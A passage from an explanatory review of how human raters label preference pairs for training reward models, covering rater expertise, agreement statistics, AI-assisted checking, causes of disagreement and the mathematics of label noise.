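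The less accurate group of raters can even agree more often. Suppose two groups each judge 100 pairs of answers, and in ten pairs the answer with the error matches a popular belief. The general raters all choose the wrong answer in those ten pairs and the right one in the other 90, so they always agree with each other. Each specialist is right on 95 pairs, but if their mistakes are independent, two specialists agree on only 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of pairs. A developer who kept the group with higher agreement would keep the less accurate one. The developer can tell which group is more accurate only if both judge pairs whose answers someone has verified.

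### Trained staff and subject specialists

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, had two groups compare the same 209 pairs of answers, on topics that included general knowledge, logic and mathematics. One group was highly educated staff with several rounds of training in rating, and the other was people hired from the general public. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and preferred opposite answers on 4.5%, or about nine pairs. On the remaining quarter, one group preferred an answer and the other called the two equal.

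Training may have helped the staff notice real differences, or it may have taught them to care about details that outsiders reasonably ignored. The test can't show which, because it had no verified answers. The staff were also experts in rating, not in subjects such as medicine or history.

The researchers then had GPT-4 judge 85 pairs, chosen with a focus on cases where the two groups had disagreed. GPT-4 matched the staff on 64% of these and the outside raters on 44%. Yan and colleagues compare the 64% with the earlier 70% and conclude that AI raters agree with experts less than people do. But this comparison puts GPT-4 at a disadvantage because the pairs it judged were more contentious.

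NVIDIA recruited subject specialists for the successor to its HelpSteer2 dataset. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions, with three to five raters for each pair of responses. Raters needed a relevant degree for science and mathematics tasks, experience as software engineers for code, and fluency in the language for non-English tasks. NVIDIA encouraged all of them to search the web but did not let them use language models.

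The degree holders agreed with each other no more than the general raters did (weighted kappa of 0.894 against 0.896). As with HelpSteer2, both figures are inflated because the researchers kept only the ratings that agreed most. A more useful comparison is between the reward models they trained on each group's ratings and tested on pairs with a known correct answer. The last column below covers pairs in which the wrong answer was longer or had more elaborate formatting.

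| Who rated the training pairs | Pairs collected | Correct on knowledge questions | Correct on coding problems | Correct when the wrong answer looks better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General raters | 18,638 | 63.6% | 59.5% | 67.5% |
| People with science or mathematics degrees | 4,918 | 63.0% | 66.7% | 70.1% |
| Software engineers | 8,857 | 74.0% | 54.8% | 52.2% |

The reward model trained on the degree holders' ratings was about as good as the one trained on the general raters', or better, with roughly a quarter as many pairs. A specialist's label may therefore be more useful than a general rater's. But the two groups rated different prompts, and more pairs from either group might have improved the reward model little.

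Surprisingly, the engineers' ratings produced the lowest score on coding. All the published coding scores are multiples of 1/42, so the gap between the engineers and the general raters is probably only two problems. The deficit is much larger in the last column, where the reward model trained on engineers' ratings did barely better than chance when the wrong answer looked better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the coding score was low because they had told the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the tests counted only correctness. This explanation also fits the result in the last column. Expertise can make a reward model better at judging facts only if the instructions make factual accuracy part of the rating. The engineers' ratings also gave the best result on knowledge questions, which their expertise doesn't explain, so the prompts and answers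 in each set must matter as well.

One result supports using more varied raters. The reward model trained on ratings by fluent speakers of 13 languages chose a short correct answer over a short wrong one 84.7% of the time, and over a longer wrong one 78.3%. For the model trained on the three groups in the table, the rate fell from 84.6% to 59.8% when the wrong answer was longer. Multilingual raters may care less about length, but they also worked for a different company and judged shorter answers, and either could explain the difference.

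Experts can disagree too. The three professional fact-checkers in Allen and colleagues' study disagreed on about half of the articles. Applying a category such as "misleading" requires judgement, unlike checking the date of a bridge collapse. Hiring experts should help most when a question has a definite answer that few people know.

### Testing raters with known answers

Even knowledgeable raters may rush, so developers can hide check items among the ordinary ones and pay a bonus to raters who answer them correctly. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) calculated how well this should work in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. If a rater's effort were fixed, the uncertainty about whether a conscientious rater passes would shrink exponentially as the number of check items, n, grew. But raters who know about the bonus can reduce their effort until they only just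 deserve to pass. The variance of the pass-or-fail result then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 25 check items to 100 cuts it by a little over half.

In an experiment with 90 online raters, check items that looked like ordinary ones separated careful raters from careless ones better than obvious tests such as "Please select the first option". The researchers chose the items on which a reward model was most confident and did not verify the facts, so a rater who knows that a popular belief is false could fail. Check items whose answers the developer had looked up could also show which raters know which subjects.

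### What fewer than 20 raters achieved

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, built a training set of 26 million preference pairs with fewer than 20 trained raters and some help from the researchers themselves. They started from 40 million pairs published by others. Raters first checked a small part of these. Language models then labelled similar pairs, using the human-checked ones as examples, and the researchers trained a reward model on the results.

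The system used the reward model's mistakes to choose which pairs to label next. Let p be the probability the model gave to the choice that a human rater had confirmed. If p was 50% or less, the system fetched up to eight similar pairs for labelling. Otherwise it fetched 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which is two pairs at p = 75%. After eight rounds, the researchers used the trained reward models and further machine judgements to filter the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human help.

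Their best reward models, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed earlier open ones with 70 billion. On a test of choosing factually correct answers, the main 8-billion-parameter model scored 84.6%, compared with 69.9% for the team's previous model of the same size. This is good evidence that a small human team can contribute to a reward model that is better at choosing factually correct answers, though the new model also had far more training data.

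In an early version of the project's dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs gave no improvement over the model trained on the small starting set. Machines labelled the added pairs, because the researchers had reserved the pairs with human labels for the first stage. The result is evidence against collecting unreliable labels in bulk, whether they come from people or machines, but it doesn't show that 12 million human judgements would be useless.

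They also compared reward models trained on two published sets of human votes from Chatbot Arena, one with about 55,000 votes and the other with about 100,000. The model trained on the larger set predicted Arena votes better (69.4% against 67.1%) but identified correct answers less well (60.3% against 64.0%). The sets contain different conversations, so the extra votes may not have caused the decline. Still, a reward model can become better at predicting human votes without becoming better at identifying correct answers.

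Curation can help by removing bad labels or correcting them. Liu and colleagues did both, and found that reversing the labels of many discarded pairs and adding them back improved the reward model further. People who checked samples agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of those it had reversed. Many of the discarded pairs were therefore informative but mislabeled.

### The same people with better tools

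None of these curation experiments compared experts with novices, but in one, the same raters labelled three similar sets of pairs with different resources for each set. The researchers trained a reward model on each set and averaged its scores on several benchmarks. The starting model scored 71.0.

| What the raters had | Reward model's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
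| Also notes on the kind of question and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also a detailed procedure, search engines and language models | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Before this experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 could therefore reflect a slightly better set of pairs, but the gain of 3.2 is too large to explain this way. In a separate test, curation by language models alone added 0.1 points.

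The full procedure required raters to use a search engine for factual claims and to have a language model run any code. They could consult language models on other questions but had to make the final decision themselves. We can't tell how much of the gain came from searching, from the models' advice or from the detailed rules. The benchmarks also covered much more than factual accuracy. But the raters' expertise can't explain the improvement, because the same people did the rating in both cases.

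These tools may also improve accuracy for less money than extra raters would. The team relabelled its human-checked pairs using several methods and counted how often each reproduced the checked label. On questions with objective answers, people without language-model tools did so 81% of the time, language models alone 75%, and language models guided by similar human-checked examples 93%. This comparison favours the assisted methods because the checked labels came from raters who had used search engines and language models.

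If the unaided raters' mistakes were independent, a majority of three would match the checked label 91% of the time and a majority of five 95%. Equaling the guided models would therefore take three to five raters per pair, and more if raters tend to make the same mistakes.

Each human-checked pair took 10 seconds to 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. In a budgeting example, Liu and colleagues assume $0.50 for a human label and $0.05 for a guided machine label. At those prices, $50,000 buys either 100,000 human labels or a mixture of 50,000 human and 500,000 machine labels. If all the human labels and 93% of the machine labels are right, the mixture contains 515,000 correct labels, at just under 10 cents each, and 35,000 wrong ones. These errors are more worrying than 35,000 random ones, because models that share a misconception will repeat it across many pairs.

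### Sending only the hard pairs to people

Another way to save money is to let a machine label the easy pairs. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) first have a language model label every pair. They then train a reward model on those labels and rank the pairs by how well its scores fit the labels. The system keeps labels that fit well, since they are probably right, and reverses those that the scores strongly contradict. People judge pairs ranked just above the reversed ones, where the machine's labels are doubtful, and these human labels count several times over when the next reward model is trained. The process then repeats.

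The researchers tested this on two datasets, using existing human labels in place of new judgements. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF, GPT-4o's choices matched human preferences 74.7% of the time. With human labels for 6% of the pairs, the reward model's choices matched 89.6% of the time. On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, the match rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% of pairs. Each targeted label improved the match about 16 times as much as a label on a randomly chosen pair on HH-RLHF, and 5 times as much on TL;DR.

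Xu and colleagues then trained policies with DPO and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their answers with those of the starting model. On HH-RLHF, the policy trained with targeted labels won 58.1% of comparisons, while one trained on human labels for every pair won 55.7%. On TL;DR, the figures were 62.3% and 60.2%. The researchers think the targeted method did better because it filtered out noisy human labels.

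The method has a serious weakness with factual errors, because a mistake that the machine makes consistently looks easy. Suppose GPT-4o prefers the confident answer about the Tay Bridge, and prefers confident answers in thousands of similar pairs. The reward model will learn this preference, and the label for the bridge will then fit its scores well, so the system will not normally send the pair to a person, expert or not. The system does ask people about a few of the best-fitting labels, less than 0.1% of the data, but only to detect a gross mismatch with their preferences. A developer concerned about facts would need to check a larger random sample of the best-fitting labels against sources.

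### Checking claims and reading critiques

In claim-by-claim checking, a person or program lists the factual statements in a long answer, such as a two-page history of the Tay Bridge. The checker then searches for evidence on each statement and marks it as supported, contradicted or not found.

Turning the results into a preference label also requires choosing how to score them. Suppose one history makes 20 claims, 18 supported and two false, while another makes eight claims, all supported. Counting supported claims favours the first history, and training on that rule could encourage long answers with some errors. Using the percentage supported favours the second, which could encourage short answers that leave out useful information.

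Critiques are a less formal kind of help. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model, to quote parts of an answer and explain what is wrong with them. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code and describe each one, so that the locations of the errors were known. Other programmers, from the pool that rated ChatGPT's training data, then looked for the bugs. These reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code and look things up, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example.

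CriticGPT and even ordinary ChatGPT still caught many more of the inserted bugs than these programmers did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this first to the programmers' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries, and finally to the difficulty of the bugs. Fifty minutes is many times longer than most preference raters get, so extra time alone doesn't ensure a thorough check. The experiment didn't compare shorter and longer reviews by the same people, so it doesn't show how much extra time helps.

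On naturally occurring errors that earlier raters had caught, programmers who used CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than programmers working alone. The assisted programmers reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did by itself, but more than the unassisted programmers did.

The team also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique and confirmed a serious problem in 24% of cases. When raters rechecked "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave a similarly poor rating to only 6%.

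CriticGPT also selected which answers the raters saw, so this doesn't mean that its critiques made them four times as good at finding errors. If it had flagged a quarter of all the "flawless" answers, raters would have confirmed problems in 6% of the full set, the same share as in the unaided review, but with only a quarter as many human reviews. If it had flagged half, the share would be 12%. Raters might also have confirmed some false alarms because they found the critiques persuasive.

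McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on the improved ratings, so the effect on a trained model remains an assumption. They warn that critic models could remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones that make training worse.

### When raters trust the tool too much

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested for this problem with an assistant that helped raters verify facts. It compared raters who used the assistant with raters who worked unaided, on items where the assistant was wrong. When the assistant showed its verdict with evidence and reasoning, the raters who used it did significantly worse on these items. Showing the assistant's confidence did not prevent this, and neither did leaving out the evidence and reasoning. Some other forms of assistance caused no statistically significant loss.

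An assistant can make individual raters more accurate and still make a panel less accurate. Suppose unaided raters are right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, while an assistant is right on 85% of items. If each rater who uses the assistant is right 90% of the time when the assistant is right but only 40% of the time when the assistant is wrong, each rater's overall accuracy rises to 82.5%.

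| | One rater | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 70% | 92% |
| With the assistant | 82.5% | 89% |

The assistant makes a single rater much more accurate, but its mistakes can mislead all eleven raters at once. Adding more assisted raters would push the panel's accuracy down towards 85%, the assistant's own accuracy. Real unaided raters share mistakes too, so the example overstates the unaided panel's accuracy. But a developer who pays for both an assistant and several raters per item may gain much less from the combination than their separate results would lead one to expect.

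*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. It also describes an alternative where people and AI raters label items separately and the developer combines their labels. For factual questions, raters could search for evidence and record a verdict before they see the AI's. Items on which the two verdicts differ would then be worth sending to a specialist.

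## Why do raters disagree, and how much of it is about facts?

Two raters comparing the same pair of answers often choose differently. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that InstructGPT's training raters agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, and that a separate team, which OpenAI hired without a screening test, agreed on 77.3%. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, raters agreed on 72% of comparisons between summaries.

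Two later studies looked at other datasets. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 graduate students re-rated 720 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed the individual ratings behind two public datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref.

| Dataset | What raters judged | Measure | Agreement |
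|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | Which summary is better | Raw percentage | 72% |
| InstructGPT, training raters | Which answer is better | Raw percentage | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT, separate team | Which answer is better | Raw percentage | 77.3% |
| HH-RLHF sample | Which answer is better, or neither | Weighted kappa | 0.40 |
| MultiPref | Which answer is better, and by how much | Weighted kappa | 0.268 |
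| HelpSteer2, all ratings | Difference between two answers' scores | Weighted kappa | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2, published ratings | Helpfulness of one answer | Weighted kappa | 0.791 |

If both answers in a pair are equally likely to win, the raw percentages correspond to kappas of about 0.44 to 0.55. So in all but the last row, agreement is well above chance but far from complete.

HelpSteer2's two figures differ so much partly because they measure different things, but mainly because the dataset includes only the ratings that agreed most. Early in data collection, before Wang and colleagues filtered the ratings and clarified the guidelines, the kappa for helpfulness was 0.465. Such filtering can produce agreement even when ratings are random. If five people each choose between A and B by tossing a coin, at least three will make the same choice, so keeping the three most similar votes always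 gives perfect agreement. HelpSteer2 is a much milder case, but 0.791 still measures agreement only among the ratings that were kept.

In HelpSteer2's early ratings, raters agreed hardly more about correctness (a kappa of 0.472) than about general quality. This may be partly because of how correctness was defined. HelpSteer2 largely reused the guidelines from *HelpSteer* (2023), which define a correct answer as one that contains no mistakes and covers everything in the instruction. Two raters could therefore accept every fact in an answer and still score it differently because one thinks something is missing.

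Discussion seems to increase agreement a lot. In the summary project, OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, no more than the raters did, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. They may have pointed out things others had overlooked, or simply persuaded each other.

### What divides raters

In MultiPref, four of the 189 raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters judged each of 12,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues called a pair divided if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. Raters strongly preferred opposite answers in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

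These shares depend on the number of raters per item. If each rater has a 10% chance of preferring the less popular answer, three raters will split on 27% of pairs, four on 34% and eleven on 69%, even though the answers are the same. A developer who adds raters should therefore expect more divided pairs.

To find out why raters disagreed, the researchers read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then labelled the causes in 50 new pairs from each dataset, and a pair could have several.

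| Cause | What raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | Which reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Errors | False statements, broken output and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
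| Complexity | How much the reader already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Refuse or refuse | Which way of declining is better | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Whether safety concerns justify a refusal | 16% | 0% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | Whether to say that the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |

The percentages in each column add up to about 160, so each pair had about 1.6 causes of disagreement on average. If the answer with a factual error is also the longer one, the raters who chose it may have missed the error or cared more about the extra detail.

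We can roughly estimate how much disagreement is about facts by multiplying the share of pairs that divided raters by the share of those pairs that involved an error. The result is 39% × 14% = 5.5% of all pairs in MultiPref and 24% × 24% = 5.8% in HelpSteer2. Nearly all the published percentages are even numbers, which suggests that they come from the samples of 50. With a sample that small, the estimates are uncertain, and HelpSteer2's 24% error share could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 37%.

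Some of these errors were not factual, since the category also includes broken output. But the calculation leaves out every error that all the raters missed. If each of three raters has a 20% chance of noticing a false date, all three will miss it 51% of the time and so won't disagree about it. Disagreement about facts can be rare because the answers are accurate or because nobody is checking them.

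Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than rater error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites their work as showing that less than a quarter of disagreement is pure rater error. But the "errors" in the table are mistakes in the answers, and none of the ten causes is a careless rater. Two answers nearly always differ in length or layout, so a reader can usually find a difference in style that might explain why raters split, even if one of them clicked the wrong button. A useful control would be to apply the same labels to pairs on which raters agreed. If 40% of those pairs also had a notable difference in length, verbosity would explain much less of the disagreement than the table suggests.

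Labelling the causes required judgement. When the three researchers labelled the same pairs, their kappa for agreement on the exact set of causes was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2.

### What a reward model learns from a divided pair

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a pair on which three of four raters prefer A should have a reward gap of ln 3, or about 1.1, and an evenly split pair should have no gap. Majority labels hide how divided the raters were, because votes of 3–1 and 4–0 both become "A is better". Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models still learn to give divided pairs smaller reward gaps. They trained 8-billion-parameter models and measured the gaps on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

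For a reward model trained to predict HelpSteer2's scores, the average gap between the two answers in a pair was 1.57 when raters agreed, 1.22 when they were divided and 1.34 when they had strong opposing preferences. A policy trained on such rewards will favour one answer in a strong disagreement almost as firmly as it favours an answer that everyone prefers.

Training on every individual rating did not solve the problem. With a single reward per answer, the model cannot distinguish two answers that everyone finds equally good from two that split raters into opposing camps, because both pairs should have a reward gap of 0.

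The researchers' solution was a distributional reward model, which predicts a mean reward μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer. The difference between two answers' rewards therefore also has a distribution. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. This lets the model predict what share of raters will give each verdict, and training brings these predictions closer to the shares observed in the data.

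For example, suppose two pairs both have an average difference of 0, but the standard deviation is 0.4 for the first and 2 for the second. The model predicts that 79% of raters will call the first pair a tie and almost none will have a strong preference. For the second, it predicts that 20% will call a tie, 23% will strongly prefer A and 23% will strongly prefer B.

Zhang and colleagues scored the models by AUROC, here the probability that a model rates a random pair that strongly divided raters as more divisive than a random pair they agreed on. On MultiPref, the standard Bradley–Terry model with majority labels scored 0.458, slightly worse than guessing, and the distributional model scored 0.615. On HelpSteer2, a version that predicts the probability of each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.648, compared with 0.489 for the best standard model. The distributional model predicted individual raters'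 choices about as well as the standard one on MultiPref (66.4% against 66.3%), but the HelpSteer2 version did slightly worse (65.9% against 67.8%).

An AUROC of 0.648 still means that the model puts about a third of such comparisons in the wrong order. The predicted spread also doesn't show why raters disagree. A pair can divide raters because one answer is twice as long or because only some of them know a date, and the model may predict the same spread for both. A developer could use the predicted spread to choose which pairs to investigate, but would probably miss a false statement that nearly all raters believe.

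### Ratings with no stable view behind them

Raters also disagree with themselves. Dsouza and Kovatchev had students judge the same pairs in two formats at different times, once by choosing the better answer or neither, and once by scoring each answer from 1 to 5. A student's choice matched the preference implied by that student's scores on 60% of pairs. Two different students agreed on 59% of pairs when choosing and 54% when scoring. The difference is clearer in kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0.50 for the same student, and 0.40 when choosing and 0.38 when scoring for different students), but much of the apparent disagreement between people may still come from each person's inconsistency.

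Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that only about a quarter of the most divisive items in one format were among the most divisive in the other. They conclude that disagreement depends more on the task's design than on the item. But each item had only two raters, so chance could produce much the same result. Suppose a fifth of items are ambiguous and cause a large disagreement 40% of the time, while the others do so 5% of the time. Only 28% of the items that caused a large disagreement in one round of rating would then do so in a second round, even though the same items were ambiguous in both.

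Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should ask whether ratings express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response:

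- A **non-attitude** comes from someone who has no view but has to answer. To detect it, a developer shows the same item again later and looks for a very different rating. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.
- A **constructed preference** is a judgement that someone forms on the spot from whatever stands out. Rewording the item without changing its meaning can reveal it. One person gave a request for help with overriding a reactor's safety systems 100 out of 100 for harmfulness, and gave a reworded version 0.
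- A **measurement artifact** comes from the rating process, for example when someone misreads the scale or skips the text. Swapping the order of the answers can reveal some artifacts, and high scores for obvious failures reveal others. One person gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that only repeated the prompt.
- A **genuine preference** stays much the same when the developer repeats, rewords or reorders the item, and it fits the person's other ratings.

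Consistency tests can't detect when raters understand the criteria differently. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive, both can still rate consistently. To find such differences, researchers have to interview raters or compare how different groups respond to particular items.

The researchers applied their scheme to 44 cases from PRISM, the project that recruited people in 75 countries. In each case, one person had scored identical replies from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because they selected only inconsistent ratings, these numbers don't show how common each kind is in the whole dataset.

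Eight of the 44 cases concerned factual questions, and the researchers classified seven of them as non-attitudes. In one, a rater scored an accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache at 89 one time and 15 the other. The researchers usually chose "non-attitude" when an answer was clearly good or bad and they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores. But that label may be wrong for factual questions, because a rater who doesn't know the rules of geocaching may have guessed both times, or looked them up in between.

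Ghafouri and colleagues also tested how inconsistent raters affect a majority vote, using PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. They considered people inconsistent if their ratings within themes, such as privacy or self-harm, varied widely relative to a random selection of their own ratings. Then they repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict on whether it was harmful. They report that removing the less consistent half of raters flipped the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half also gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average.

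The 18.6% probably overstates the effect of removing inconsistent raters. In the paper's appendix, 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half of raters voted, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 18.6% matches the two counts combined. If that is how it was calculated, removing the inconsistent raters flipped only about 11% of prompts.

The measure of consistency is also questionable, because prompts within a theme can differ in how harmful they are. One rater might give 10 to a question about how a school records grades and 80 to a request for pupils' personal details, while another gives both 80. The first rater's scores have a wider spread, but that may reflect better judgement. The researchers leave open whether filtering by this measure would improve a reward model.

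Repeating a factual question can reveal a rater who is guessing, but not one who is sure of something false. A rater who is wrongly sure that the Tay Bridge fell in 1878 will choose the answer with that date every time.

### Questions with more than one defensible answer

Raters sometimes choose different answers when neither is wrong. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was not formed until 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Labelling one year as the better answer counts the other as a mistake, although each is a reasonable answer to a slightly different question.

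The dates are only an illustration. The study used 107 prompts about contested matters such as religion, workplace rights and language policy. For each prompt, three of the 20 Malaysian participants marked each of three AI answers as acceptable or not. On 79% of prompts, two or more answers were each accepted by at least two of the three people. Keeping only the most popular answer would have discarded others that a majority also accepted.

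Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small to estimate how common this is in Malaysia. The 79% is also close to what random approval would produce. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw, and if each person had accepted each answer at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they saw merit in different answers. For example, on a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted an answer with practical advice, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and business norms.

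When people in the study could accept as many answers as they liked, they accepted more than one 70% of the time. If they had been forced to choose only one, the data would have contained a winner for every prompt and no sign that another answer was also acceptable.

Factual questions can be ambiguous too. "When did the Tay Bridge open?" could refer to the bridge that opened in 1878 and later collapsed, or to its replacement, which opened in 1887. A good answer could give both dates or ask which bridge the user means. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge preferred the first approach. On a set of underspecified prompts, it gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to those that asked for clarification. In another test, answers that asked for clarification lost in five of six cases. Training a model on such judgments could discourage it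 from asking questions that would prevent factual errors.

### Telling four causes apart

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task and the raters. It separates systematic variation, which a model can learn to predict, from random variation. A developer who wants fewer factual errors needs a more practical way to sort disagreements, by whether they come from carelessness, missing knowledge, ambiguous questions or differences in taste.

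The votes alone don't show why raters disagree. Suppose 70% of raters choose answer A and 30% choose B. Perhaps only 30% know the relevant fact, or 30% read the question differently, or 30% like shorter answers. The same split would appear if 60% of raters chose at random and the rest chose A. Collecting more ratings would measure the split more precisely but wouldn't explain it. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski on a related task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. In that work, disagreement persisted as ratings accumulated, and noise alone could not account for it.

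The developer could instead return to the people who rated a sample of the divided pairs. To check for carelessness, the developer can mix in easy pairs with verified answers and repeat some earlier ones. A careless rater will make mistakes or change their mind even on the easy pairs, while someone who lacks specialist knowledge will mostly get those right. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 others in between, and estimate that 5% repetition would add $250 to a $5,000 project. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a rater's state can change during the work, so it makes sense to spread the repeats across a working session.

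Raters can report separately which answer they prefer, which they think is more accurate and how sure they are. If they agree about accuracy but still prefer different answers, the split is probably about taste. Reported doubt is a useful sign that a judgment may be unreliable, though it misses cases where raters are confidently wrong. In *VeriTrail* (2025), raters checked claims against source articles, and agreement fell to 0.38 on a chance-corrected scale for claims where at least one rater reported uncertainty.

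If raters disagree about accuracy, the developer can show them a reliable source. A contemporary report of the Tay Bridge disaster should change the minds of those who chose 1878, which would indicate that they hadn't known the date. If raters still disagree, they can write down what they think the question means. If they then agree on the answer to a more specific question, such as "When did the first Tay Bridge open?", the original question was ambiguous.

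| Cause | What resolves the split | What more raters per item would do | Bearing on factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A second, careful look | Average out random slips | Direct, if the slip favours a false answer |
| Missing knowledge | A reliable source | Help only if most raters know the fact | Direct |
| Ambiguous question | A more specific prompt | Measure how many people read it each way | Partial, since either answer may mislead some users |
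| Different taste | Often nothing | Measure how common each taste is | Indirect |

Raters' tastes affect a model's accuracy mainly through length and hedging. Some people find "I'm not certain, but I think it was 1879" honest, and others find it irritating. Neither group has made a factual mistake, but their choices help determine whether the model admits doubt or guesses. Raters can also disagree about a pair of answers for several reasons at once, so a rater may change their mind about the date after seeing a source and still prefer the more confident answer.

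All these checks begin with disagreement, so they miss any false statement that every rater accepted. To find those, the developer would have to randomly sample pairs on which raters agreed and check the winning answers against sources. If the winning answers in 300 such pairs contained no factual errors, the developer could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all agreed pairs had a winning answer with a factual error.

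## What does random labelling error do to the reward?

Of the reasons why raters disagree, carelessness is the easiest to describe mathematically. Suppose slips are equally likely on every pair. Let p be the share of careful judgements that would favour answer A, and let η (eta) be the noise rate, the chance that a slip reverses the label. A recorded label favours A if a careful rater would choose A and no slip occurs, or if a careful rater would choose B and a slip does occur:

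observed preference = (1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = (1 − 2η)p + η.

At a noise rate of η = 0.25, a true preference of 90% appears in the labels as 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 = 70%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this shrinks the reward gap from ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The gap can't exceed ln((1 − η)/η), which is 1.10 at this noise rate, even if careful raters all agree.

The Bradley–Terry model already allows for some disagreement. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive it by assuming that each rater judges the two answers with a personal bias, which changes the choice mostly when the answers are close. Random label flips, by contrast, affect obvious pairs as often as close ones.

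Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula gives

observed preference − ½ = (1 − 2η)(p − ½).

The better answer therefore stays ahead as long as η is below one half. At one half the labels carry no information, and above it they favour the worse answer. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, since its purpose is to identify good ones. By that standard, random flips are fairly harmless.

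But a smaller lead is harder to distinguish from chance. With n labels, chance typically moves the observed share by about 1/(2√n), so if labelling error multiplies the lead by 1 − 2η, detecting it equally reliably takes roughly 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels.

| Noise rate | A 90% preference appears as | Reward gap | Labels needed | Highest possible agreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
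| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 1× | 100% |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 1.6× | 82% |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.8× | 68% |
| 25% | 70% | 0.85 | 4× | 62.5% |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 25× | 52% |

The last column is ½ + ½(1 − 2η)², the agreement when careful raters would be unanimous and their slips are independent. A dataset's measured agreement therefore limits how much random error it can contain. InstructGPT's raters agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, so their noise rate from independent slips was at most about 16%. In their work on noisy preferences, Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of the pairs in real datasets are noisy. Other datasets may be noisier than InstructGPT's, but such estimates may also include shared errors, which don't reduce agreement.

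### Why flips do damage even when the order survives

With unlimited labels for every pair, flipped labels would only shrink the gaps between reward scores. But most pairs have just one label, and the standard loss gives flipped labels a lot of influence. If a reward model scores correct dates 3 units above wrong ones, a correct label pulls on the model with a strength of 1 − σ(3), or 0.05, and a flipped label with 0.95. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, they supply 87% of the total pull.

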